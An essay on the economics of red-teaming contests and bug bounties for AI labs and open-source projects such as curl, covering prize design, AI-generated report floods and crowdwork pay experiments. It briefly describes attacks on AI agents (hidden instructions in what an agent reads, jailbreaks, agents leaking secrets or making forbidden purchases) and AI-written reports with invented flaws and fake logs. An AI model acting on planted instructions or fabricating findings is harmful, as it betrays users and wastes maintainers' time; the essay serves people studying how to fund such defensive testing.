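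Attacking a robust model looks like an uncertain problem. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, only 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. It's also hard to know whom to invite. Jeppesen and Lakhani's *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010) found that in 166 scientific contests, people were more likely to win if their expertise was further from the problem's field. Kahn reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) that the best red teamer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

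### What the AI contests paid for

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, started its contests in September 2024. By December 2026 it had run 19 of them and collected 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Labs and government institutes sponsor many of the prizes and get data in return. One attraction for them is that human contestants keep adapting, whereas models become robust to fixed sets of known attacks, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre.

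| Contest | Prize pool | Entrants | Attempts and submissions | Successful attacks | Prize money per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's first contest, 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | 100,000 attempts, 10,000 submissions | – | $63 |
| UK AI Security Institute agent challenge, 2025 | $171,800 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | 62,000 | about $86 |
| OpenAI's Kaggle challenge, 2025 | $500,000 | over 5,900 | over 600 submissions | – | about $85 |
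| Gray Swan's contest on hidden instructions | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions | 8,648 | $86 |

The UK challenge asked people to make 22 anonymous AI agents misbehave in 44 specific ways, such as revealing a secret or making a forbidden purchase. The organisers released new targets in four weekly waves. AI judges gave instant verdicts, and entrants could appeal to human experts at the institute. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how the organisers split the money.

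| Prize | Amount | Who could win it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | The top 40 in each of the first two waves, the top 60 in the third and the top 100 overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Everyone, in proportion to their successful attacks |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break a model in every way that a wave asked for |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
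| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to succeed |

The shared pools are a variant of Tullock's contest. An entrant with 2% of the successful attacks gets 2% of the money instead of a 2% chance of winning all of it, so the incentive is the same but the risk is much smaller. If entrants had made 3,000 successful attacks in the first two waves, each attack would have earned $5.

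First place on the overall leaderboard paid only $2,000, whereas the simplest version of Moldovanu and Sela's model recommends a single large prize. A flatter split makes sense if the sponsors wanted a large collection of attacks as well as the best one. They did use the contest to build a benchmark of 4,700 attacks chosen from the entries, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Gray Swan and the institute's paper on the results.

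Gray Swan (2025) published the results a month later, and they show a problem with counting successful attacks. Five people tied for first place with 924 each, and speed decided their order. That was probably the maximum, in which case a cleverer attack could no longer raise their score. The person in fourth place won the most money, $9,262 across all the prizes. The top ten won about 31% of the pool, and only 161 people won anything.

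OpenAI's contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, had almost the opposite design. Sculley, Marks and Howard's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025) offered ten equal prizes of $50,000 and nothing to lower-ranked teams. Each team could report up to five flaws. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK institute and elsewhere scored each flaw from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and the insight behind the method. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants but only about 600 ranked entries. Equal prizes have the same weakness as a pass mark, because a team sure of a place in the top ten wins no extra money by improving its entry.

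Gray Swan opened its largest contest in October 2026. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded a $300,000 prize pool for attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. A human had to supervise any AI agent under test, and Gray Swan would bar contestants who ignored a misbehaving agent.

Contests are cheap for sponsors. Entrants in the UK challenge averaged about 900 attempts each. If each attempt took only one minute, that is 15 hours of work for $86, or less than $6 an hour, compared with a median of $90 in job adverts for red teamers. Tullock's formula can't explain this if people value their time at close to the advertised rate. Some entrants may have overestimated their chances, and others probably enjoyed the work or wanted a job. The top ten also won fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and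 the institute.

### Discouraged entrants

In the models, average entrants hardly try when there are many strong rivals and only a few prizes. The organizers of the UK challenge tried to prevent this with newcomer prizes, shared pools and long leaderboards. Weekly waves also helped, because someone who joined late could still win a later wave.

Even with these measures, about nine in ten participants won nothing. Gray Swan also paid out only to people who had earned at least $100 in total, and carried smaller amounts over to future contests. At $5 per successful attack, someone without another prize would have needed 20 successful attacks to get any money.

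Organisers can also give weaker entrants easier targets. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of these participants solved the introductory task, but about 34% solved the last one. Easy early tasks give beginners some success, although the lab learns little about its defences from their solutions.

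### Many copies of one attack

A contest that counts successes encourages people to reuse whatever works. In the largest family of near-identical attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found, all 63 attacks came from one person. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A lab benefits from knowing that an attack works so widely, but it could have learned that from one report and a list of targets.

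The UK challenge gave each person only one point per model and type of misbehaviour. People therefore couldn't score repeatedly by breaking the same model in the same way, but they could still use one method against many targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a template that, with small changes, produced 58% of all the target behaviours on one Google model and 33% on a Meta model. The rule for over-refusals was stricter, because each person's examples had to differ meaningfully from one another, even across models. A similar rule for attacks would remove more copies, but someone would have to judge which of 62,000 entries were different enough.

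A contest can also pay only the first person who succeeds. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), which runs contests for breaking into phones, computers and other products, gives the prize for each target to the first contestant to compromise it. This removes the reward for repeating a rival's success, but it also gives slower entrants less reason to join.

Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a milder version, with bonus points for early solutions and for levels that few teams solved. Labs can also pay extra for novelty directly, as OpenAI did through its Kaggle scoring.

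### Methods that entrants keep to themselves

Contestants have reason to keep their methods secret, since a rival who learns one can use it to overtake them. The UK challenge banned entrants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after it ended. Secrecy protects the reward for finding an attack and makes agreements among contestants harder, but it also means that many people waste time rediscovering the same attacks.

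Sharing solutions early also has a drawback. *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015) reports a field experiment that Boudreau and Lakhani ran with a computational biology problem. When contestants had to disclose their solutions during the contest, they built on each other's work efficiently, but they experimented less and searched a narrower range of approaches. A lab that wants many different attacks should therefore probably keep entries secret until the contest ends.

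The organisers still need to see the methods. Gray Swan's platform records unsuccessful attempts too, so it collects far more than the winning entries. But the records don't show what participants were thinking, or any attacks they saved for the next contest. Prize rules can encourage people to hold attacks back. In HackAPrompt 2.0, according to Learn Prompting, the shortest successful attack on a target earned $500, but a rival could take over the prize with a shorter one. Someone with a very short attack would do best to submit it just before the deadline. Bounties for the first break and ties decided by speed give people a reason to submit immediately.

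OpenAI's Kaggle rules dealt with secrecy more directly. Entrants had to explain how they found each flaw, and they scored better if others could reproduce it. Their findings stayed private until the deadline and timestamps established who was first, so they could register a discovery early without helping their rivals. The contest required two weeks of expert judging, which would be hard to repeat for one with tens of thousands of submissions.

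### Fewer people who can win

As models improve, contests need more skilled entrants. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in 2024 clever red teamers could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes much more technical expertise, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, and Fredrikson thinks that number would be falling if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep them.

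Higher prizes may attract fewer extra entrants than a lab would hope. In Tullock's model, when n people compete for a prize V, each expects a profit of V/n² before any entry cost. If each must first spend F on learning the tools, people enter until n reaches about √(V/F). With a $10,000 prize and a cost of $100, that is ten people. If harder models raise the cost to $400, only five enter, and the lab has to offer $40,000 to get ten again. The five would each work harder than the ten did, but the lab would lose some of the variety that made open entry worthwhile.

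The contest on hidden instructions drew far fewer people than the UK challenge, but it also offered less than a quarter of the money, so the attendance figures don't show whether the pool is shrinking.

The main alternative to raising the prize is making it easier to enter. Gray Swan's redesigned Arena runs beginners' challenges between its large contests and gives people certificates they can show to employers. The best performers can get invitations to paid testing work. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors from among its contestants (Gray Swan, 2025). It also runs private contests for labs, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. These contests are open only to vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

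## The case for paying per verified flaw

People keep finding flaws after a contest's closing date. A bug bounty has no deadline, so it can reward those later finds, and the developer owes no rewards while nobody finds anything.

An open offer also reaches more people than a lab could hire, and different people notice different flaws. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites an experiment in which 30 people reviewed a small web application that contained seven flaws. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95% of the time. The paper also cites research on Chrome and Firefox suggesting that bounties were a cheaper way to find flaws than hiring full-time security researchers.

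The main drawback is that somebody has to read the reports that turn out to be wrong. With AI, such reports take almost no effort to write, and some well-known programmes have closed or cut back as a result.

### From report to payment

Each programme publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for, and usually a table of rewards by severity. One of the best-documented programmes is for curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on phones, cars and games consoles and has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its rewards ran from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

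Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes how the project handled a security report in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). The reporter submitted it through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes, where only the reporter and curl's seven-person security team could see it. Someone on the team usually replied within an hour. The team then triaged the report, checking whether it was valid, how serious the flaw was and whether somebody else had already sent it.

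Triage took anything from hours to several days. The team closed most reports quickly and moved bugs that posed no security risk to a public list. If a report described a real vulnerability, the team and the reporter agreed on its severity and worked out a fix. The project then published the vulnerability with a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue.

Programmes normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, because a second report adds little. This rule matters more now that many people run the same AI tools and find the same flaws. If ten people have found a flaw that pays $1,000 and each is equally likely to report it first, each will earn $100 on average. Anyone who spends another day confirming that the flaw is real also risks losing the reward to someone who reported it without checking.

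Disclosure terms specify when reporters may discuss their findings. The curl project made its reports public after closing them, including mistaken ones, so that newcomers could see what the team had accepted and why. AI labs often require a non-disclosure agreement.

With a table of rewards, the developer has to guess in advance how much money it takes to get people to look for flaws. Laszka and colleagues describe an older proposal by Schechter that avoids this guess. The reward grows steadily and drops back to its starting value whenever the developer accepts a report. The developer pays little while flaws are easy to find, and the current reward roughly measures how hard they have become to find. This could suit AI models, since labs can't easily predict how hard a new model will be to break. A red teamer might delay reporting a flaw to let the reward grow, but would risk someone else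 reporting it first.

### What AI labs pay for

Labs treat ordinary software flaws separately from harmful model behaviour. An ordinary flaw might let one ChatGPT customer read another's conversations, and engineers can fix it by changing code. OpenAI's first bounty, opened in 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000, covered only flaws of this kind. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

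OpenAI later raised the top reward for ordinary flaws to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026 it raised most of the other rewards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. It still pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, or up to $172,000 with bonuses.

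OpenAI pays some of the bonus money through a multiplier for high-quality reports, because it says a reliable demonstration of a flaw helps its engineers fix it. A loyalty programme with five tiers also pays larger bonuses at the higher ones. Short campaigns will have their own bonus pools for people who test new features.

OpenAI applied the new rates to reports that were still waiting for a decision, and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days. Without such a rule, anyone who expects rewards to rise has a reason to delay reporting a flaw. The top-up removes that reason only if the rise comes within 30 days of the original reward.

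Separate bounty programmes cover harmful model behaviour. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn, who covered its launch for the technology site Digit. It is mostly for failures of AI agents. It pays, for example, when an OpenAI agent performs a forbidden action on the company's website at scale, or when someone bypasses the company's controls against automated accounts. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, but OpenAI pays for some of them through private campaigns.

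A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, compares the labs' offers.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets | $7,500 | No jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology bounty for GPT-5.5 | A single jailbreak that works on all five test questions | $25,000 | Approved applicants only, non-disclosure agreement, about three months |
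| Anthropic, jailbreak bounty | New jailbreak techniques that work on a wide range of harmful biology questions | $35,000 | Approved or invited people only, non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI products | Rogue actions, leaks of users' data, theft of a model and similar attacks | $20,000 | No jailbreaks or factual errors |

Anthropic's top reward was $15,000 in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025, when the offer lasted about a week. That month it also opened a public form for submitting jailbreaks, with a biological weapons question as the test, but didn't promise to pay people who used it. Google bases its rewards on the importance of the product as well as the type of flaw, so a flaw in its search engine earns more than the same flaw in its note-taking tool.

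The maximum rewards are a poor guide to what people earn. When the post was written, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had paid for six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. A red teamer paid the median advertised rate would earn that in less than three hours.

### Are the safety bounties too narrow?

The post argues that labs need bounties for model behaviour because the dangerous flaws in a released model are the ones the lab's own tests missed. Ordinary users may also run into failures a tester wouldn't think to look for, such as an email that takes over their agent. Many people already post jailbreaks online for fun, and a reward gives them a reason to tell the lab. The lab can use the reports to train the next model or, in an extreme case, to take the current one offline.

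The post criticizes the rule that planted text must take over an agent at least half the time. An attack that works on only 5% of attempts would still take over about 50 agents if a criminal sent it to 1,000 people. Similarly, someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs a jailbreak to work only once.

The rule does save the lab some effort. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, the lab has to run it five times if it works half the time, but 59 times if it works 5% of the time. Those extra runs would be a serious burden if a person had to watch each attempt, but a small one if software can run the attack and recognise success. OpenAI's detailed rules, as the post quotes them, do accept less reliable attacks with a severe effect if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

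The post also recommends that OpenAI and Google accept jailbreaks that yield dangerous information. OpenAI's original objection, that such problems have no direct fix, is somewhat weaker now that the company pays for biology jailbreaks in private campaigns. Excluding jailbreaks from its public program keeps out many trivial reports, such as those of a model using rude language. But it also means that someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak between campaigns, or who has no record in security or biology, may have nobody to sell it to.

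Secrecy makes it hard to tell how well these programmes work. Six small rewards could mean that OpenAI's agents are robust, which the post gives as the most likely explanation. They could also mean that few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI rejects reports it should pay for. Labs have a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, but they could still publish how many reports they rejected and why, with harmless examples.

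That information would also help people decide whether to take part. A skilled researcher who can't tell what the lab will accept may not want to spend a week on a report, but someone who can produce one in a minute loses almost nothing by trying.

### When a report is worth sending

Let p be the chance that a report is valid, B the bounty, c the cost of writing the report and f the penalty for an invalid one. The reporter gains on average by sending it if

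p·B > c + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose p is 2%, the bounty is $1,000 and there is no penalty. The expected reward is $20. If the report takes $100 worth of work to write, sending it loses $80 on average. If an AI model can write it for $1, sending it gains $19 on average, and someone who sends 100 such reports can expect to make about $1,900.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance of validity at which a report is worth sending:

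p = (c + f)/(B + f).

If a verified flaw pays $1,000 and rejected reports carry no penalty, a report that costs $100 to write breaks even at a 10% chance of being verified, and one that costs $1 breaks even at 0.1%. The lower cost of writing has removed people's reason to discard their weaker guesses.

The programme pays to triage those guesses. If triage costs $200 a report, each valid finding costs $1,333 to identify when 15% of reports are valid, $4,000 when 5% are, and $10,000 when 2% are, not counting the bounty. The $200 figure is realistic for curl. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At $50 an hour, $200 would cover four hours.

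In Laszka and colleagues' model, a programme pays a bounty B for each valid report, gets a value V from it, and spends C processing any report, valid or not. If a report has probability p of being valid, the programme gains from it on average only if p·(V − B) is more than C. With V at $10,000, B at $1,000 and C at $200, p must be above about 2.2%. Reporters who can write a report for $1 will send any with more than a 0.1% chance of being valid, so the programme loses money on average on reports with a chance between 0.1% and 2.2%.

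The p in the reporter's decision is the reporter's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. Stenberg told an audience at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, that many people honestly think a chatbot will find a security flaw if they ask it to. Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects to make $499 from a $1 report, and a $100 penalty would cut that only to $449. Penalties can deter people who know their reports are weak, but they are much less effective against people who wrongly believe their reports are good.

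### What happened at curl

The curl bug bounty opened in April 2019 and worked well for years. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, an average of about $1,150 each. More than 15% of reports were valid before the share fell below 5% in 2025.

Stenberg had seen the first signs earlier, in December 2023, when a neat report in good English described a flaw in curl's handling of one type of connection and suggested a fix. He read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw. He then asked the reporter several questions, got made-up answers and closed the report that afternoon. In May 2025, another report included a detailed log from a debugging tool, but the log was fake and the function listed in it as the cause did not exist.

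The team tried several remedies before it gave up on the bounty. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Stenberg also ridiculed the worst reports in public, which helped a little. The team ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

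Reports became less frequent at first, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* noted after two weeks. But GitHub's reporting tools turned out to be poor, so the team went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. The number of reports then rose far above its old level, and so did their quality.

| Period | Cash reward | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
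|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | Two to four a week | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | No | More than one a day | – |
| Late October 2026 | No | About ten a day for several days | – |

The spring figures come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). He wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented flaws had practically disappeared by October, although all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

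AI tools were improving around the time the bounty ended, so its end may not be the reason reports got better. Producing a working demonstration of a flaw used to be a difficult part of the reporter's job, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". AI first made reports easier to write and then made them easier to check, so people who used good tools could discard false findings before sending them.

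Money also can't fully explain the earlier flood of reports to curl. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose. At FOSDEM, an audience member said that a project with no bounty had seen a 600% increase in reports. B can include more than cash, since public credit for finding a flaw in software that billions of people use looks good on a CV.

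The later reports were more often valid, but triaging them took more work overall. If the number of weekly reports goes from 3.5 to 7 and validity from 5% to 15%, the team learns of one real vulnerability a week instead of one every six weeks. At $200 a report, the cost of finding each one falls from $4,000 to $1,333, but the weekly triage cost doubles from $700 to $1,400. Good reports also take longer to assess. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each takes hours to days. In May he wrote in *The pressure* that he was spending nearly all his time on them and was worried about his colleagues' health.

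Most of the flaws are also minor. Anthropic's free OSS-Scanner service uses AI to search important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In November it sent curl 45 claims in a single email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 (80%) were real bugs that posed no security risk, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Earlier in the year, only about 43% of reports to curl had been plain bugs. Stenberg thought the claims were well researched but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily, though the team had also become stricter.

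The curl project now handles flaws of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this lets more people share the work but doesn't reduce it. Attackers get slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw before users have the fix. The team had considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but reporters can appeal to the CVE programme, and another organisation would then publish the flaws.

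### GitHub and Google

GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private programmes in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

Google went further with its bounty for the open-source software it releases, such as the programming language Go. From 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. The company blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google may still accept reports on some code that affects its cloud products, and it promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

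In the same month that Google was overwhelmed by invalid reports, Stenberg said curl hardly got any made-up ones. Google was paying and curl wasn't, which fits the idea that cash attracts weak guesses. But the two may also have counted differently. Of the 45 claims Anthropic sent to curl, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing, yet a programme that pays only for vulnerabilities would count 40 of the 45 as invalid.

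Google asked people to send some of their findings to its Patch Rewards Program instead, which pays for improvements to the security of its open-source code. This makes the contributor do more of the work, and it can reduce the time reviewers spend on the first check, because software can test a proposed change. At curl, about 200 automated jobs test each proposed change, and Stenberg says nobody needs to spend time on the change until it passes.

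### Getting reporters to check their findings

A bounty normally pays for valid reports and charges nothing for invalid ones. Laszka and colleagues show that reporters then have no reason to check anything. In their model, a reporter spends time t searching and finds D(t) possible flaws, of which a share Φ are real. Time v spent on checking settles whether I(v) of them are real. The reporter sends everything except the findings that turned out to be false, so the number of valid reports is Φ·D(t) however much checking takes place. If an hour is worth W to the reporter, the payoff is

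B·Φ·D(t) − W·(t + v),

and the best choice of v is zero.

One remedy is to accept reports only from people whose past reports were accurate enough. To reach an accuracy of α, a reporter has to check a share of their findings equal to

(α − Φ)/(α·(1 − Φ)).

Suppose 15% of someone's findings are real and the programme requires 50% accuracy. The person has to check about 82 of every 100 findings, which removes 70 false ones and leaves 15 real and 15 false. If each check takes $50 worth of time, checking adds about $41 to the average cost of a finding. With a bounty of $1,000, a new finding is worth $150 on average, so without the requirement the person would keep searching until the next one took more than $150 worth of time. The requirement lowers that limit to about $109. The programme gets far fewer false reports, but it also loses some real ones because the person stops searching sooner.

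HackerOne introduced an accuracy requirement of this kind and limited how many reports each person could send in a given period. The limit discourages false reports because each one uses up a slot that a real report could have filled. By the company's own count, the two measures cut the share of invalid reports from 54% to around 25%. That was about a decade ago, when writing a report took more effort than it does now.

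In the submission rule, the penalty f is the value of the reputation that a false report destroys. It is close to zero for someone who can quickly escape a bad accuracy record by opening a new account. Programmes can address this by requiring accounts to be older or by making an established account worth more. OpenAI's loyalty tiers make established accounts worth more, much as an efficiency wage gives a labeler a job worth keeping, but they discourage false reports only if such reports put a person's tier at risk.

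Laszka and colleagues prefer to reward accuracy directly, which lets each reporter decide how much checking is worthwhile. OpenAI's multiplier for good reports has a similar aim. Suppose a thorough demonstration adds 50% to a $1,000 bounty and takes $50 worth of work. Someone who is 80% sure of a flaw expects the demonstration to earn an extra $400, while someone who is 2% sure expects an extra $10 and won't bother. The multiplier improves reports from people who have good reason to believe they are right, but it doesn't stop others from sending a weak report and hoping for the basic bounty.

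A deposit would stop some of them. In the earlier example, a deposit of about $22, which the programme keeps if the report is invalid, would raise the reporter's break-even chance of success from 0.1% to 2.2%, the same as the programme's. A serious researcher who spends $100 on a report with a 15% chance of success would still expect a profit of about $31, down from $50 without the deposit. But the deposit has to be modest. Schechter proposed making reporters pay the full cost of processing, and a fee of $200 would turn this researcher's profit into a loss.

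Stenberg rejected deposits for curl because international payments and refunds are a lot of work, and because deposits would keep out some people with real findings. An AI company that already bills customers around the world could manage the payments more easily than a small open-source project, but even a $22 deposit is several days' pay for some of the people who label data for AI labs.

Programmes can also choose who may report. The curl project had its best results with people it knew. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers at Aisle, a security company, used AI tools on curl's code for about a year and found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group. They also wrote several dozen changes to the code. A private programme makes it easier to build such a relationship, and for biology jailbreaks a lab has reasons besides reducing triage work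 to know who is taking part. But a private programme would have missed the lawyer who became the best red teamer on Gray Swan's original Arena. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests letting newcomers prove themselves in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive.

Ending cash rewards is the simplest remedy, and curl's experience shows that a well-known project can still get plenty of good reports without them. An AI lab shouldn't count on the same goodwill, because it would be asking for free work on a commercial product, whereas curl's volunteers help a project that anyone can use. Somebody else may also be willing to pay for a good jailbreak.

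Automatic reproduction looks most promising for AI labs. A reporter could submit an attack in a standard form, and software could run it against the model many times before anyone reads the report. If this cut the cost of checking a report from $200 to $2, and 5% of reports were valid, identifying each valid finding would cost $40. In the example, the lab would gain from checking any report with more than a 0.02% chance of being valid, and reporters who pay $1 to write a report already hold back those with less than a 0.1% chance. The flood of reports would therefore stop being a problem, at least for attacks that software can judge.

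A jailbreak bounty with five fixed questions comes close to this, since the lab decides in advance what counts as success. OpenAI requires "plausible and material harm" for some agent failures, which a person still has to judge, and curl's maintainers have found that AI tools are bad at judging how much a flaw matters.

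## Does the pay change how hard people work?

Labs that offer bonuses, prizes or bounties expect people to work harder when good work earns more. Supporters of flat pay expect extra money to increase the amount of work but not its quality, and to make no difference to people who already care about the job. Pay can raise output. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) cites a study by Edward Lazear in which workers at a car-glass company performed significantly better after it switched from an hourly rate to a rate per unit installed. But installed windscreens are easy to count, and labs also need to know whether pay makes people's judgments more careful.

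### More work or better work

The closest evidence comes from Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks that resemble labeling. Mason and Watts (2009) paid workers there between 1 and 10 cents a task to put images in order. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* summarises the result: higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. This gives only limited support for flat pay, because pay in the study didn't depend on quality, so workers could earn more by doing more tasks but not by taking more care.

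Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, tied some of the pay to quality. They compared 14 social and financial incentive schemes on a rating task and found little difference between most of them. Workers did better than the control group when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers, which is mildly encouraging for peer prediction. But with so many schemes, one or two could do well by chance. The bonuses were also only 3 cents, on top of a base payment of 30 cents.

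Harris found that bonuses made people judge the relevance of résumés more accurately but more slowly. Ming Yin and colleagues offered bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on top of base pay of 1 cent and found that the size of the bonus made no difference, but they had no group without a bonus.

Ho and colleagues ran a series of experiments to find out why these results conflicted. In the first, 1,000 people proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes. The base payment was 50 cents. One group got another dollar regardless of how they did, while a second group got the dollar only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Half the participants were also guaranteed that the researchers would accept their work if they found at least one mistake. When a buyer rejects work on Mechanical Turk, the worker earns nothing for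 it and gets a worse approval rating.

| Pay on top of the 50 cents | Mistakes found, no guarantee | Mistakes found, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline | 1.5 fewer |
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | About the same as baseline |
| $1 for finding 75% | 1.3 more | No significant effect of the guarantee |

Both ways of paying the extra dollar raised quality by the same amount, but the conditional bonus was cheaper because only about half the workers earned it. The bonus cost about 36 cents per extra mistake found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional payment.

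The guarantee made people less careful. Ho and colleagues conclude that flat pay on Mechanical Turk is already performance pay to some extent, since workers worry about rejection. It is similar to an hourly wage that a labeler can lose by idling. That worry could explain why paying everyone more improved the work, but it is probably not the whole explanation. People with the guarantee had almost nothing to fear, yet they still found about 1.5 more mistakes on average when they got the unconditional dollar. Some may have doubted the guarantee, or worked harder because the pay seemed fair.

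Next, the researchers varied the pass mark for the bonus among 585 workers. Offering a dollar for finding at least 25% of the mistakes others found raised the average number found by 1.1, and requiring 75% raised it by 1.2, although the evidence for the 25% mark was weaker. Requiring 100% didn't clearly help, perhaps because some people thought they couldn't earn the bonus.

Setting the bonus target as a fixed number of mistakes worked much worse than setting it as a percentage. Each article contained 20 planted mistakes, so 25% could mean five at most. But people who had to find "at least 5" found 1.9 fewer mistakes than people who had to find 25%, and about 0.8 fewer than people with no bonus. They read just as far down the page, so they may have read less closely once they knew they had earned the $1 bonus. Labelers who know the exact pass mark and can reach it easily have the same reason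 to put in less effort.

The size of the bonus mattered too. In a comparison of 451 workers, larger bonuses for reaching the 75% mark had a clear effect, but a 5-cent bonus did not. Workers found 1.4 more mistakes on average for each extra dollar of bonus, although most of the gain came before the bonus reached a dollar. Bonus size explains much of the earlier disagreement. Shaw and colleagues offered too little to change behaviour, and even the smallest of Yin's bonuses was four times the base payment, so it may already have produced as much effort as any bonus could.

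### When effort improves the answer

Ho and colleagues also invited 800 workers, 200 for each form of pay, to decide whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. A 50-cent base plus a dollar for getting 80% right produced better work than a flat $1.50, and it cost less. Surprising people with an extra dollar after they had accepted the job worked no better than advertising the higher pay from the start.

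The same dollar bonus barely improved transcription. When 220 people copied out handwritten text, those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room to improve. Another 400 people transcribed short clips of heavily accented speech. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, but none of the three bonuses the researchers tried improved it, presumably because trying harder doesn't make an accent much easier to understand.

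The tasks differed in whether people who took longer did better. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, and each extra minute on the images with 0.17 more correct answers. In transcription, slower workers were no more accurate. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend that the buyer first run a pilot at flat pay, record how long each person takes, and consider a bonus only if the slower workers do better.

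The pilot is worth running because guesses can be wrong. Vaughan, one of the researchers, admits in *Making Better Use of the Crowd* that the team often guessed wrong about which tasks people would do better if they tried harder. The pilot can also mislead, because it compares different people. Conscientious workers might be both slower and more accurate, even on a task where a careless worker would be no more accurate for slowing down.

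A lab could run this pilot on its golden questions. Finding a wrong date in the fourth paragraph of a letter is much like proofreading, so a bonus would probably help. Choosing between two decent letters may be more like transcription, since a labeler who has read both carefully may gain little from rereading them. Harris's résumé task is the closest of these experiments to judging a chatbot's answers, but even there the researcher could measure performance.

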